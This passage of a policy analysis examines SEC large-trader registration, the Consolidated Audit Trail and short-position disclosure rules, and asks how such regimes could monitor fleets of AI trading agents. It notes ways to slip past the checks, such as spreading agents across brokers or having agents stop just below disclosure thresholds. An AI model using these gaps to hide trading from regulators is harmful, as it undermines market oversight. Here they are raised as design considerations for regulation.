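If Lakeshore doesn't register, the SEC has to rely on Lakeshore's brokers. A broker that knows or has reason to know that a customer has reached a level without registering must treat it as an "unidentified large trader". The broker doesn't have to stop trading for the customer, but it must assign a temporary code starting with "ULT", such as ULT00001-0000, and keep the customer's name, address, tax number and account opening date on file. To qualify for a legal safe harbor, which the SEC expected most brokers to use, the broker must also warn the customer that it may need to register.

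A broker only has to consider trades that go through its own accounts, even if it knows that the customer also trades elsewhere. Each of Lakeshore's brokers sees $6 million a day and has no reason to suspect anything. If all 40 accounts were at one broker, it could match them by name or tax number and find the full $24 million. A firm can therefore escape the brokers' check, even unintentionally, by spreading its agents across several brokers.

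### Costs and confidentiality

In 2011, the SEC estimated that the rule would affect about 400 large traders and 300 brokers. It expected the brokers to bear nearly all of the cost:

| Task | Initial cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large traders: registering and updating Form 13H | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| Brokers: adapting their record systems | $31.8 million | Minimal |
| Brokers: answering the SEC's requests | None listed | $16.2 million |
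| Brokers: checking for unidentified large traders | $4.0 million | $1.2 million |

This works out to about $3,300 for each large trader to register and $106,000 for each broker to adapt its systems. The industry thought these figures were far too low. One brokerage firm expected to spend $3 million to $4 million on its systems alone. An industry technology group put the annual cost of checking for unidentified traders at $30 million to $750 million.

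The $750 million figure assumed that 1,500 brokers would each need the equivalent of a full-time compliance officer. The SEC replied that brokers would only have to check their own records, which makes the high estimate implausible. Its answer on systems costs was weaker, because it said $106,000 was an average and some firms would pay more, but didn't show that the average was right. All these figures are forecasts, and both sides had an interest in the result.

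Traders worried more about confidentiality. The SEC had originally proposed that traders list every brokerage account number on Form 13H. Wellington Management, an investment firm, said its clients had more than 400,000 such accounts. Others pointed out that account numbers sometimes contain personal information and warned about theft or accidental disclosure. The fund manager T. Rowe Price and a trade group for investment advisers asked the SEC to watch for people misusing the data to trade ahead of large orders.

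The SEC dropped the account numbers and asked only for the names of brokers. One trade group said even that list is sensitive, because news that a large trader had left a publicly traded broker could move the broker's stock price. Form 13H filings are exempt from public records requests, but the SEC may still have to share them with Congress, other federal agencies and the courts.

Dropping the account numbers shows that a regulator can often protect privacy better without losing much. The SEC can still get account details from a broker when it needs them, without storing hundreds of thousands of account numbers it may never use. A register of AI agents could work the same way, with deployers keeping the detailed records and the authority only a list of deployers.

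There is less evidence about the effect on liquidity. European and Swiss banking groups warned, without providing data, that investors might avoid the rule by switching from US stocks to swaps, futures or securities listed abroad. The SEC cited a 1990 Senate report, which found that large-trader reporting in US futures markets had generally not driven traders overseas. This evidence is indirect, but it seems more persuasive than the banking groups' warning. Hedge funds' main objection to faster Commitments of Traders reports is that rivals could use them to work out a fund's strategy. That objection is much weaker here because the SEC doesn't publish the data.

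### How well firms comply

Some brokers have failed to carry out the checks. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, describes problems from its inspections in *Large Trader Reporting*. Some firms had no written procedures for the rule, some didn't look for unidentified large traders, and some left the identification number out of the records they sent to regulators. FINRA doesn't give the number of firms in each group, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are.

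The clearest case is the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald. From at least August 2017 until May 2023, it failed to keep the required records on more than 100 customers it should have recognized as large traders (Brasseur, 2023). Cantor hadn't been doing the daily and monthly reviews. These customers should have been easy to find, because their trading at Cantor alone was enough to reach the large-trader levels.

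Cantor was also a large trader itself. It filed Form 13H in November 2011 and didn't file another annual report until March 2021, according to White & Case's *Large Traders and Broker-Dealers Reminded of Rule 13h-1 Obligations*. The SEC knows which traders it has given numbers to, so a missing annual report should be easy to detect. It's unclear whether the SEC overlooked the gap or noticed it and did nothing.

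Cantor agreed to pay $1.4 million. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that SEC examiners had publicly warned brokers about the same kinds of failures in 2020, more than two years before Cantor's ended.

Cases against traders who don't register are even less common. In 2024, the SEC settled with 11 investment managers over missing reports, mostly about their holdings. It had previously brought very few cases for failing to file as a large trader, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Charges for Form 13F and Rule 13H Reporting*. AltsWire reported that only two of the 11 cases, against the pension manager Nationale-Nederlanden and the investment consultant NEPC, involved Form 13H. Neither firm paid a penalty for that violation, because both had reported themselves.

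The small number of cases could mean that most large traders register, or that the SEC rarely finds the ones that don't. The two self-reported cases don't help show which is true. The Cantor case suggests that at least some violations go unnoticed for years. A similar rule for AI agents would probably need a way to check registrations against independent records like the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock and options orders that an SEC concept release revisited in April 2026.

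### When agents have different owners

Rule 13h-1 can identify a fleet like Lakeshore's because one firm controls every agent. It can also cover a deployer that has authority to trade for its customers. Suppose a deployer manages 2,000 customers' accounts and sells 500 shares from each in one day, at $50 a share. Because the deployer has discretion over all the accounts, its trades total $50 million and it must register.

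Now suppose that the 2,000 customers are strangers who each run their own agent, with only the model in common. Together the agents sell as many shares as before, but each customer has traded only $25,000, and no one has discretion over all the accounts. The company that developed the model has no authority over any of the accounts and may not know that they exist.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. Even if every customer had to register, the SEC would have 2,000 separate numbers and nothing to connect them.

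The rule sometimes lets a broker disregard a total it can already see. If the 2,000 customers traded through an omnibus account, in which an intermediary pools many customers' orders, the broker would see $50 million of sales in that account, well above the daily level. But the SEC says a broker may decide there is no large trader behind an omnibus account if it knows that none of the customers reaches a level individually. This makes sense for finding powerful traders, but the disregarded total would reveal the agents' combined selling.

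Other cases fall between these two. Suppose a deployer's agent picks every trade and the customer taps "approve" without reading the details. The customer has the formal authority, but the deployer arguably makes the decisions, which could be enough to give it investment discretion. The rule attributes an employee's choices to the employer but has no equivalent provision for software. Depending on the SEC's interpretation, the same 2,000 accounts could belong to one large trader or to none.

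To group agents by model, the SEC would need to know which model each agent uses. Large traders already describe their trading strategies on Form 13H, so they could report their models there too. Brokers' systems also have to handle accounts with more than one identification number, because two large traders sometimes share discretion over an account. A broker could store a model label in much the same way, but it would have to trust the customer to report the model correctly and to report any changes.

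Even then, the SEC would learn only about agents whose owners are large traders, unless it also changed who has to register. Its 1991 proposal would have covered traders above certain size thresholds and also anyone engaged in program trading, which usually means buying or selling a whole basket of stocks at once, often by computer. A similar rule for trading by AI agents would reach small accounts, but it would also require a great many ordinary investors to register.

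## The Consolidated Audit Trail: recording every order

Rule 13h-1 applies only to traders who reach its thresholds, but brokers and exchanges report stock and options orders of every size to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database. Each order carries a code for the customer behind it. Regulators can therefore add up the orders later in whatever way a question requires, instead of deciding in advance which totals to collect.

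In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the CAT, through Rule 613. Until then, regulators who wanted to follow an order across several markets had to merge records in different formats, which was slow and led to errors, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place. A FINRA subsidiary runs it for them.

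### The life of an order

Suppose an AI agent tries to sell 500 shares. The CAT would receive reports like these:

| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.100 | Broker receives the order | Broker |
| 10:00:00.110 | Broker sends it to an exchange | Broker |
| 10:00:00.115 | Exchange receives it | Exchange |
| 10:00:00.400 | Exchange sells 300 of the shares | Exchange |
| 10:00:45.000 | Agent cancels the other 200 | Broker and exchange |

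The system uses the order numbers in these reports to link the reports into a chain, and gives the chain one ID. The older Electronic Blue Sheets contain only completed trades, so they would show only a sale of 300 shares.

Cancelled orders are important evidence of manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders, waits for the price to dip, buys, and then cancels the sell orders. In a record of completed trades, this looks like an ordinary purchase.

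The data arrives too late to stop a sell-off in progress. Firms must report by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators get the raw records a day after that. The corrected and linked version is due six days after the trade. The CAT also leaves out futures, so if an agent bought stocks and sold stock index futures against them, only the stock purchases would appear.

### How the customer code works

The original plan called for brokers to report customers' Social Security numbers. Brokers now run each number through a formula and report only the result. An isolated database transforms this result again to produce the customer code that regulators use.

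All brokers have to use compatible formulas, because a person's accounts will match only if the same number always produces the same result. The first step is therefore weak protection on its own, since anyone with the formula could try all one billion possible nine-digit numbers. The isolated database and the second transformation presumably make such a search much harder.

If Lakeshore Capital spread its 40 agents across four brokers, all 40 accounts would still share the same customer code in the CAT. A regulator could use that code to find the full $24 million a day even if Lakeshore never registered.

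The code works less well for foreign customers, who may give different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several codes. It also identifies a single customer rather than a corporate group, so a parent company with four subsidiaries would probably have a different code for each, whereas its large-trader number covers them all.

The CAT is most useful where Rule 13h-1 fails completely, as with the 2,000 strangers whose agents share only a model. It contains all their orders, so an analyst could add up the million shares, see how close together the sales began, and check whether the same accounts had bought or sold at the same times before. The 2,000 accounts make about two million pairs, and with enough days of data, a correlation too weak to detect in any one pair could be clear across all of them.

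The analyst still wouldn't know what caused the pattern. Two thousand people who read the same newsletter could leave a similar one, and the SEC's description of what firms report doesn't include whether an AI model was behind an order, or which one.

### Why it cost so much

In 2016, the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The budgets have been far higher:

| Budget | Annual cost |
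|---|---|
| 2025, as first approved | $248 million |
| 2025, revised in May | $228 million |
| 2025, revised in November | $188 million |
| 2026 | $156 million |

One reason is that the CAT took in 154 trillion records in 2024, about ten times the 14.6 trillion a year that the planners expected. Options quotes, which computers update constantly, grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

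The savings came mostly from processing and storing less. In December 2024, the SEC relaxed the requirements for options market makers' quotes and allowed cheaper storage for old working copies of the data. In September 2025, it loosened the deadlines for linking records. In March 2026, it approved a spending cap and let the exchanges delete market makers' options quotes after six months and all data after three years.

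Deleting old data limits which questions regulators can answer later. Cantor Fitzgerald failed to keep proper records on large traders for almost six years. A database that goes back three years would cover only about half of that period, even for an investigator who started when the failures ended.

Another problem is that the people who pay for the CAT have little control over it. Under the funding model the SEC approved in March 2026, brokers pay two-thirds of the fees, but only exchanges and FINRA have votes on the committee that runs the system. FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else.

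The American Securities Association (ASA), a financial industry trade group, challenged the previous funding model in court and won in July 2025. The CAT then had to draw on its reserve. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) showed that the reserve held $119 million and would run out by the end of September 2026 without new fees. The ASA sued again eight days after the SEC approved the new model. Even if the suit fails, brokers' fees under that model stop after March 2028.

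All these figures leave out what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports. The SEC was still asking them for that information in April 2026.

### Removing the names

The CAT holds the trading history of ordinary investors, almost none of whom are suspected of wrongdoing. Critics object to the government collecting these records without a warrant, and worry that hackers could steal them. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the ASA's president, Chris Iacovella, calling the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. In February 2026, the court agreed to keep the case on hold until mid-July.

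The SEC has responded to the privacy objections by removing personal data in stages:

| Date | What brokers no longer had to report |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the US |
| January 2026 | Names and addresses of foreign individuals, companies and authorized traders |

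The January 2026 order also made the earlier exemptions permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already had. To identify the customer behind a code, a regulator now has to ask a broker.

The exchanges also asked for comments on dropping the customer codes to save money, but did not formally propose it. The New York Stock Exchange had already said it needed the codes to police its markets. Industry representatives warned that without the codes, regulators would send brokers more requests for records, which would also cost money. The codes therefore stayed in place, even though many of the same firms were complaining about the CAT's costs.

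Removing the names makes a leak less harmful, but it doesn't make the data anonymous. Someone who knows that a neighbor bought 137 shares of one company on Monday and sold 42 shares of another on Thursday might find only one code with both trades. They could then use that code to find the neighbor's other trades.

### The 2026 overhaul

In April 2026, the SEC opened a review of the CAT and related records with a concept release (file S7-2026-12), which the agency uses to seek comments before proposing any rule. The SEC asked whether regulators need the CAT at all, who should own it, and whether there is a cheaper way to recognize the same customer at different brokers. It also invited comments on civil liberties and on balancing privacy and regulators' needs differently.

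The review covers possible changes to other data sources and related rules, including large-trader reporting. The SEC also raised the possibility of modifying or replacing the Electronic Blue Sheets, which it uses to request large traders' records from brokers. The customer code already serves part of the large-trader number's purpose, since regulators can use it to find a customer's total without relying on the customer to register. But it can't replace the number entirely, because large traders also describe their strategies and corporate structure on Form 13H.

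In July, the SEC's inspector general was investigating a leak of the agency's case files. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports that the ASA argued the leak proved the danger of holding personal data. The leak did not involve the CAT, so it is evidence about the SEC's security in general.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins announced in August that the agency would restructure the CAT's funding and rescind the 2012 rule. By then, the SEC had received hundreds of comments, and Atkins said their common theme was that it should take more responsibility for managing and funding the system (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). In a letter about the plan, Atkins promised to make the transition as seamless as possible (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*).

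On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed replacing the rule with Rule 17a-26, under which brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organization it chooses. The SEC would own the system and Congress would fund it. Comments are due by January 25, 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

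The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Two brokers' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so if agents at different brokers started selling less than 100 milliseconds apart, the timestamps alone wouldn't show which went first.

Randall reports that the plan is meant to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. Earlier measures have already saved $92 million compared with the first 2025 budget. Cutting another $100 million from the 2026 budget would be much harder, because the SEC intends to collect nearly the same data.

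### For and against keeping the trail

The argument for the CAT is strongest when regulators are investigating market crashes or manipulation across several markets. A regulator reconstructing a crash needs to know which orders came first, including those that never led to a trade. A manipulator can place misleading orders through one broker and profit through another. Without a shared customer code, the regulator would have to query each broker separately to connect the two accounts.

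Critics say this doesn't justify the expense, or keeping records on everyone to investigate a few. Citadel Securities (2025), a large trading firm, argued that the SEC was avoiding Congress's control over spending by leaving the CAT out of its budget. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* blamed the funding model for cost overruns and legal uncertainty, and recommended moving the CAT into the SEC's budget.

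The best evidence would be a count of the investigations that succeeded because of the CAT and would have failed with Blue Sheets and requests to brokers. Much of the debate has instead been about who should pay, and there is now broad agreement on that. SIFMA (2026), the main trade group for US brokers, urged the SEC to fund and run the system, and it supported the November proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe also favored funding from Congress, but want all exchanges to have equal access to the data.

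The ASA also welcomed the proposal, which is harder to understand because government surveillance is one of its main objections and the plan would give the government direct ownership of the database. Removing the names addressed that objection much better than a change of owner would. If Congress funded the CAT through the SEC's annual budget, a government shutdown could also disrupt it, as the 2025 shutdown interrupted the Commitments of Traders report.

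### A central log for AI agents

A central log of every action by every AI agent would extend the CAT's approach far beyond the stock market. Storage might cost less than the CAT's history suggests. The CAT's 2025 and 2026 budgets work out to between $1 and $1.60 per million records at 2024 volumes. At that price, recording 1,000 actions a day by each of 10 million agents would cost about $4 million to $6 million a year.

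The real cost would probably be much higher. A stock order is a short record with a few standard fields, while an agent's action might involve a whole email or web page. The CAT's operator already uses computing power to convert brokers' reports into a common format, and agents' actions vary far more than stock orders do. There would also often be no second record to check an agent's report against, whereas a broker's report can be checked against the exchange's own report of the order.

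Privacy would be the greater obstacle. The CAT is still useful without names because regulators mostly need to know what someone traded and when. But deleting the user's name from an agent's log does little to protect privacy if the log also contains the user's messages, travel plans and medical questions.

A central log could instead hold only the time, the type of action and a code for the controlling person, while deployers kept the contents. The CAT now works similarly, as its central database holds the trades and brokers keep the names. This would be enough to measure how much agents do and how often they act together. But even a record that someone's agent contacted a cancer clinic reveals something private, so the log would have to leave out many kinds of action altogether.

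Brokers already report every stock order to the CAT, so regulators wouldn't need a new log for stock trading. The SEC could add a field showing whether an AI agent placed the order. It could then calculate agents' share of orders for any stock on any day, including orders from accounts far too small to fall under Rule 13h-1. The difficulty is that brokers would have to know when a customer is using an agent.

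## Public disclosure of large holdings and short positions

The SEC keeps large-trader filings confidential, and the public can't search the Consolidated Audit Trail. Other rules make large investors' positions public, sometimes under the investor's name. Economists have measured how trading changed when governments introduced or tightened several of these rules. The dispute over faster futures reports lacked this kind of evidence.

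Some of the rules cover short selling, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. An investor who has sold borrowed shares equal to 1% of a company's issued shares has a short position of 1%.

### Named holdings, named short positions and anonymous totals

In the United States, investment managers with at least $100 million in listed stocks and similar securities must publish their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance*, by Agarwal, Mullally and colleagues, notes that managers have up to 45 days after the quarter ends to file and can leave out small positions. If a manager buys a stock on January 2, the public may not find out until the middle of May, and if the manager sells it on March 30, the holding never appears on the form. The form doesn't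 cover short positions, and a manager can ask the SEC to keep a particular holding confidential for up to a year.

The European Union publishes much more current information about short sellers. Since November 2012, anyone whose short position reaches 0.5% of a company's shares has had to disclose it under their own name by 3:30 p.m. on the next trading day, and again each time it crosses another 0.1%. Short sellers report smaller positions confidentially to the national regulator. The threshold for these confidential reports was originally 0.2%, and the EU later lowered it to 0.1%, according to Akin Gump's *EU Net Short Position Disclosure Threshold Lowered to 0.1%*.

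*Flying Under the Radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2016) describes how the hedge fund company Marshall Wace bet against the airline Lufthansa in autumn 2015. Marshall Wace disclosed a short position of 0.59% on October 29, 0.61% on November 2 and 0.71% on November 5. The notices showed that it was still increasing its short position, and roughly how fast. It couldn't have avoided disclosure by using derivatives, because the rule counts those too.

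The United Kingdom inherited the EU rules and replaced them on July 13, 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, no longer names individual short sellers, according to its *Changes to the UK Short Selling Regime* (2026). It adds up all short positions of at least 0.2% in a company and publishes a single total two working days later, without revealing how many investors are behind it.

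The SEC adopted a similar design, Rule 13f-2, in 2023. Managers with a short position of more than $10 million or 2.5% of a company's shares would report it every month, according to ACA Group's *The SEC Postpones Reg SHO Amendments*. The SEC would keep the reports confidential and publish totals.

Nobody has had to file yet. In August 2025, a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the SEC, without striking it down, to consider the combined economic impact of this rule and a related one on securities lending. The SEC then postponed compliance until January 2, 2028, as Free Writings' *SEC Order Delays Compliance Dates for Securities Lending Reporting* (2025) explains, and the first reports are due that February. The requirements may change before then, because Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal to reduce the rule's costs, with a target date of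 October 2026.

The United States has a simpler anonymous total, called short interest. Twice a month, brokers report the short positions in their own and all their customers' accounts to FINRA, which publishes a total for each stock (Committee on Capital Markets Regulation [CCMR], 2022).

| Rule | Who reports | What the public sees | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13F (US) | Managers with at least $100 million | Each manager's holdings, by name | Quarterly, up to 45 days late |
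| EU short-selling regulation | Anyone short 0.5% or more | Each position, by name | Next trading day |
| UK rules since July 2026 | Anyone short 0.2% or more | One total per company | Daily, two working days late |
| Rule 13f-2 (US, from 2028) | Managers short more than $10 million or 2.5% | Totals | Monthly |
| Short interest (US) | Brokers, for all accounts | One total per stock | Twice a month |

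Short interest is the only one of these disclosures that includes small investors. Ten funds that were each short 0.19% of a British company would together be short 1.9%, but the FCA's total would omit all of them.

### What the British totals reveal

The FCA's new totals show total short selling better than the named positions did. Shortly before the change, Morningstar's *The 25 Most-Shorted UK Stocks Right Now* (2026) reported that investors were short 12.07% of the housebuilder Vistry. Jackson (2026) reported 19.7% for August 3. Some of the increase may reflect new bets against Vistry, whose short positions had already been growing that spring. But the new figure also includes positions between 0.2% and 0.5%, which used to be confidential. After the switch, many more companies passed the 3% threshold for Morningstar's *The Most-Shorted UK Stocks Right Now*.

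The totals can still reveal a single investor's position. Ticker's *UK Short Interest*, a page that republishes the FCA's data, lists a total of 0.33% for Petra Diamonds. Every position in a total is at least 0.2%, so two would add up to at least 0.4%, and the whole 0.33% must belong to one investor. Under the old rules, this position wouldn't have been public because it is below 0.5%. When only one investor is shorting a company, the reform hides their name but makes their position public much sooner.

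A minimum-count rule like the CFTC's would fix this, but the FCA can't adopt one, because the law requires it to publish a total even when only one investor has reported.

The FCA also left the old named positions online. The first anonymous totals covered positions held at midnight on July 9, the last date in the named archive. Suppose the archive showed three funds with combined positions of 2.1% in a company, and the new total was 2.55%. The remaining 0.45% must have belonged to one or two investors with positions too small for the old public list. This subtraction worked on the first day but becomes less reliable as the named funds trade.

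One firm that responded to the FCA's consultation worried that traders would feed the totals into their systems and work out who was behind each change. It suggested rounding the totals to one decimal place, but the FCA kept two. Since investors report again only when they cross a 0.1% step, a daily change in the total may often come from a single fund.

Five respondents made the opposite complaint, arguing that names help the market judge how significant a short position is and let companies talk to the people betting against them. The FCA replied that it had no choice about names under the law, and that the totals would give a better picture of the overall short position. The early figures support the FCA's claim about the totals, but companies can't use them to identify the short sellers they want to talk to.

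### How publicity can raise or lower trading costs

Publishing a position can make it more expensive to sell. *Revealing shorts* (Jones, Reed and Waller, 2014) cites Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen's 2005 model of predatory trading, in which some traders know that another investor has to sell and exploit this by selling first and buying back later.

Suppose a fund must sell 1 million shares of a $50 stock, and every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by 10 cents. If nobody knows about the sale, the price falls from $50 to $49, and the fund receives an average of $49.50 per share. If a rival finds out and sells 500,000 shares first, the price is $49.50 when the fund starts and $48.50 when it finishes. The fund then receives an average of $49 per share, $500,000 less in total than if it had sold in secret. The rival buys back its 500,000 shares as the price recovers to $49, and makes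 $500,000. The market becomes less liquid when the fund needs liquidity, because a trader who might have bought from the fund is selling alongside it.

Short sellers face the same danger in reverse. If others know that a fund is heavily short, they can buy the stock to push up the price and force the fund to buy it back at a loss, a tactic called a short squeeze.

But announcing a trade can also make it cheaper. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer analyzed this in 1991 as "sunshine trading". Buyers normally offer a large seller a lower price because the seller may know something bad about the company. A pension fund that sells only because it has pensions to pay can announce its order in advance. If buyers believe the explanation, they have less reason to demand a discount, and the notice gives more of them time to prepare. In the example, if enough buyers turned up to halve the price impact,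 the fund would receive $49.75 per share instead of $49.50.

Whether an announcement helps therefore depends on why the investor is trading. It helps a seller with no special information, provided enough buyers compete for the shares. A hedge fund that has spent months discovering that a company is overvalued can't use it, because its order does reflect special information. Other traders may also pay more, because once uninformed traders have announced their orders, buyers have more reason to be suspicious of the rest.

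Rules like Form 13F reveal positions after the trades, which has a different effect. Agarwal and colleagues model it with an equation from Albert Kyle's 1985 theory of informed trading:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold)

Here λ (lambda) measures how far the price moves for each share of net buying, so a lower λ means a more liquid market. Dealers set λ high when they think whoever is trading knows more than they do. If skilled investors have to publish their positions, dealers learn some of what they know directly instead of guessing it from orders. In the model, λ falls and everyone can trade more cheaply, but the skilled investors earn less from their research.

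### What happened when mutual funds published more often

Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions on a change in US rules. In May 2004, the SEC began requiring mutual funds to publish their portfolios four times a year instead of twice, still with a delay of up to 60 days.

The study compared stocks in which active mutual funds owned a large share with stocks in which they owned little, over the year before and the year after the change. Liquidity improved more in the heavily owned stocks. When fund ownership was one standard deviation higher, illiquidity fell by an additional 0.13 to 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the measure.

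The rule did not cause all of the improvement in liquidity. Stocks with more hedge fund or index fund ownership also became more liquid, although the rule didn't apply to hedge funds and disclosing an index fund's portfolio reveals no secrets. But the improvement was significantly larger for stocks with more active mutual fund ownership than for either group. It was also smaller or absent when the researchers repeated the test around November 2006, when no rule changed. This is convincing evidence that the rule improved liquidity, though probably by less than the headline figures.

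The change that brought this improvement also lowered the best funds' returns. Funds that had been in the top quarter saw their returns fall by 7 to 14 percentage points a year relative to other funds. Most of that decline probably reflected earlier good luck that didn't last, since funds that top a ranking one year tend to drop back the next. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted the decline among top funds that had already been publishing quarterly by choice, and made the same comparison for 2006. The remaining loss was 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points a year.

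This is a big loss, given that the published data could be two months old. It was larger for funds that built or sold their positions slowly, and for funds that invested in small companies that few analysts follow. Some evidence suggests that skilled funds adapted by trading faster and moving into stocks that other investors understood better. If so, the rule may have discouraged some of the research that makes prices accurate.

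In February 2026, the SEC proposed returning to quarterly publication of mutual fund portfolios, reversing a 2024 decision to publish them more often, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes extended Form N-PORT deadlines and return to quarterly reporting* (2026). The CFTC is moving toward publishing its futures reports more often, but those contain only totals, while the mutual fund reports name each fund.

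### Short sellers who stop just below the line

Jones and colleagues studied how Europe's named disclosures affected trading. Countries introduced the rules on five different dates between 2008 and 2012, so the researchers could separate the effect of disclosure from other market events. Their study covered 12 countries and 3,647 disclosed positions in 771 companies.

After the rules took effect, short positions fell by an average of 1.88% of a company's shares. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best prices at which traders can buy and sell, narrowed by 0.41%. By that measure, disclosure improved liquidity, as it did for mutual funds.

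The 2014 draft concluded that disclosure had no serious unintended consequences. The published version, Jones, Reed and Waller (2016), reports an important drawback in that prices also became less informative. Both results make sense if well-informed short sellers traded less. Dealers lose money to people who know more than they do, so they can offer better prices when those people stay away. Ordinary investors then trade more cheaply, but overpriced stocks can stay overpriced for longer.

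Jank and colleagues found direct evidence that some short sellers hold back. They obtained Germany's confidential reports from November 2012 to March 2015, which include positions too small for the public list. About 79% of the open positions on any day were below the 0.5% line. The table shows what investors did when a position was at its highest level so far, so that crossing 0.5% would make it public for the first time:

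| Size of position | Chance that the next change is an increase | Average time spent at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.39% | 42% | 21.3 trading days |
| 0.40–0.49% | 34% | 26.0 trading days |
| 0.50–0.59% | 51% | 16.7 trading days |

Investors whose short positions were just below the disclosure threshold were less likely to increase them and stayed at that level longer. Positions that had been higher in the past didn't show this pattern. Most of the investors holding them had already appeared on the public list and had little left to hide. The pattern is therefore hard to explain by anything other than the disclosure rule.

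Many of these investors seem to have had good information. In a later version of the paper, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2019) estimated that when the disclosure threshold may have been holding a short seller back, the stock later underperformed by 1.0% to 1.4% a month. These stocks were overpriced, and investors who probably knew it had stopped selling them short.

Why investors hide their positions matters for the design of a disclosure rule. In the published version, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2021) found no evidence that investors hid positions because they feared short squeezes or higher borrowing costs. Some investors never disclosed any position, which suggests a general policy of preventing competitors from reverse engineering their strategies. A longer delay before disclosure might be enough for investors who fear squeezes, because they could finish trading first, but it wouldn't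 stop competitors from learning a strategy from old trades.

The UK's switch to totals could test this explanation. The 0.5% line no longer matters there, so the cluster of positions just below it should disappear from the FCA's confidential data. If some investors dislike even anonymous publication, a new cluster may form just below 0.2%, where the FCA wouldn't see it. Researchers could detect the German cluster only because the confidential reports started well below the public line. That is a good reason to use two thresholds in any similar regime.

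### Copycats

Fund managers often say that disclosure lets others copy them for free, and their behavior suggests they believe it. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* examines holdings that managers had asked the SEC to keep off their initial Form 13F reports. These holdings performed unusually well for up to 12 months and tended to take longer to build. Managers apparently asked for confidentiality to protect valuable ideas while they were still buying.

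Institutional Investor's *Is Hedge Fund Secrecy a Sign of Skill Or a Red Flag* cites a 2017 study that found hedge funds' performance drops after they start filing Form 13F. Copying by other investors may be part of the reason. But funds often reach the $100 million filing threshold after a run of good returns, so some decline would be likely anyway.

The evidence that short sellers copy one another is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that after one investor disclosed a short position, another was more likely to disclose one in the same stock within a month, especially if the first was large or had an office nearby. However, total short selling in the stock didn't rise after a disclosure. The stocks also returned about 5% less than expected over the next 90 days. They didn't rebound, as they would have if a crowd of short sellers had pushed the price too low. The researchers think the investors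 most likely reached the same conclusion independently.

*See it Say it Shorted* (2023) found that when hedge funds voluntarily announce their short positions, some other funds start adding to their own short positions afterward. The announcers' positions peak four days before the announcement. They apparently want other funds to follow them, but only after they have finished selling. Mandatory disclosure with a one-day delay takes away this choice of timing.

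Anonymous totals may offer some of the benefits of disclosure without helping copycats as much. Swedroe summarizes a study by the economist Kahraman on the effects of more frequent reporting of US short-interest totals. By one measure, prices became 7% more efficient on average. They also reacted on the days the totals came out, particularly for stocks with large increases in short selling. Readers could learn that many investors thought a stock was overpriced, but not whose research had found the problem.

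In Europe, by contrast, prices became less informative after investors had to disclose their positions by name. This suggests that naming investors causes much of the harm, but the European rules also had a much shorter delay before disclosure, and no study has separated the two effects.

### What an agent operator would give away

Suppose Lakeshore Capital, the firm with 40 trading agents, has found a pattern in company accounts that often comes before bad news. When the agents spot it, they build a short position together, selling 0.1% of the company's shares each day for ten trading days. The company is worth $2 billion, nobody else is short, and the agents begin on the first trading day of a month. The rules would reveal the trade at different times:

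| Rule | First public sign | Position at the previous close | Is Lakeshore named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Day 6 | 0.5% | Yes |
| UK | Day 4 | 0.3% | No |
| Rule 13f-2 | After the month ends | 1.0% | No |
| Form 13F | Never | – | – |

The UK's total appears first, and it could alert other traders while Lakeshore still has most of its selling to do. The EU's disclosure comes later but would probably hurt Lakeshore more in the long run. After a dozen trades, a competitor would have a dated list of the companies Lakeshore had bet against. It could search those companies' accounts for what they had in common, then short the next such company before Lakeshore did. With anonymous totals, the competitor wouldn't know which of hundreds of short positions were Lakeshore's.

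Agents could be easier to reverse engineer than human managers, because software that applies the same instructions every time leaves a more regular pattern. If the agents run on a commercially available model, a competitor could also give that model the same accounts and see what it recommends. This is speculation, since the studies of mutual funds and German short sellers used data from before such agents existed. Agents could also make avoidance easier, because an operator could instruct them to stop at 0.49%.

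The delay an operator needs depends on how long its trades take. If Lakeshore's agents opened and closed their positions within a morning, nobody could use a report published the next day to trade ahead of them. But a report that was weeks old would still expose an operator that builds positions over several months. A single delay for all agents would therefore either hold back harmless information about fast traders or reveal too much about slow ones.

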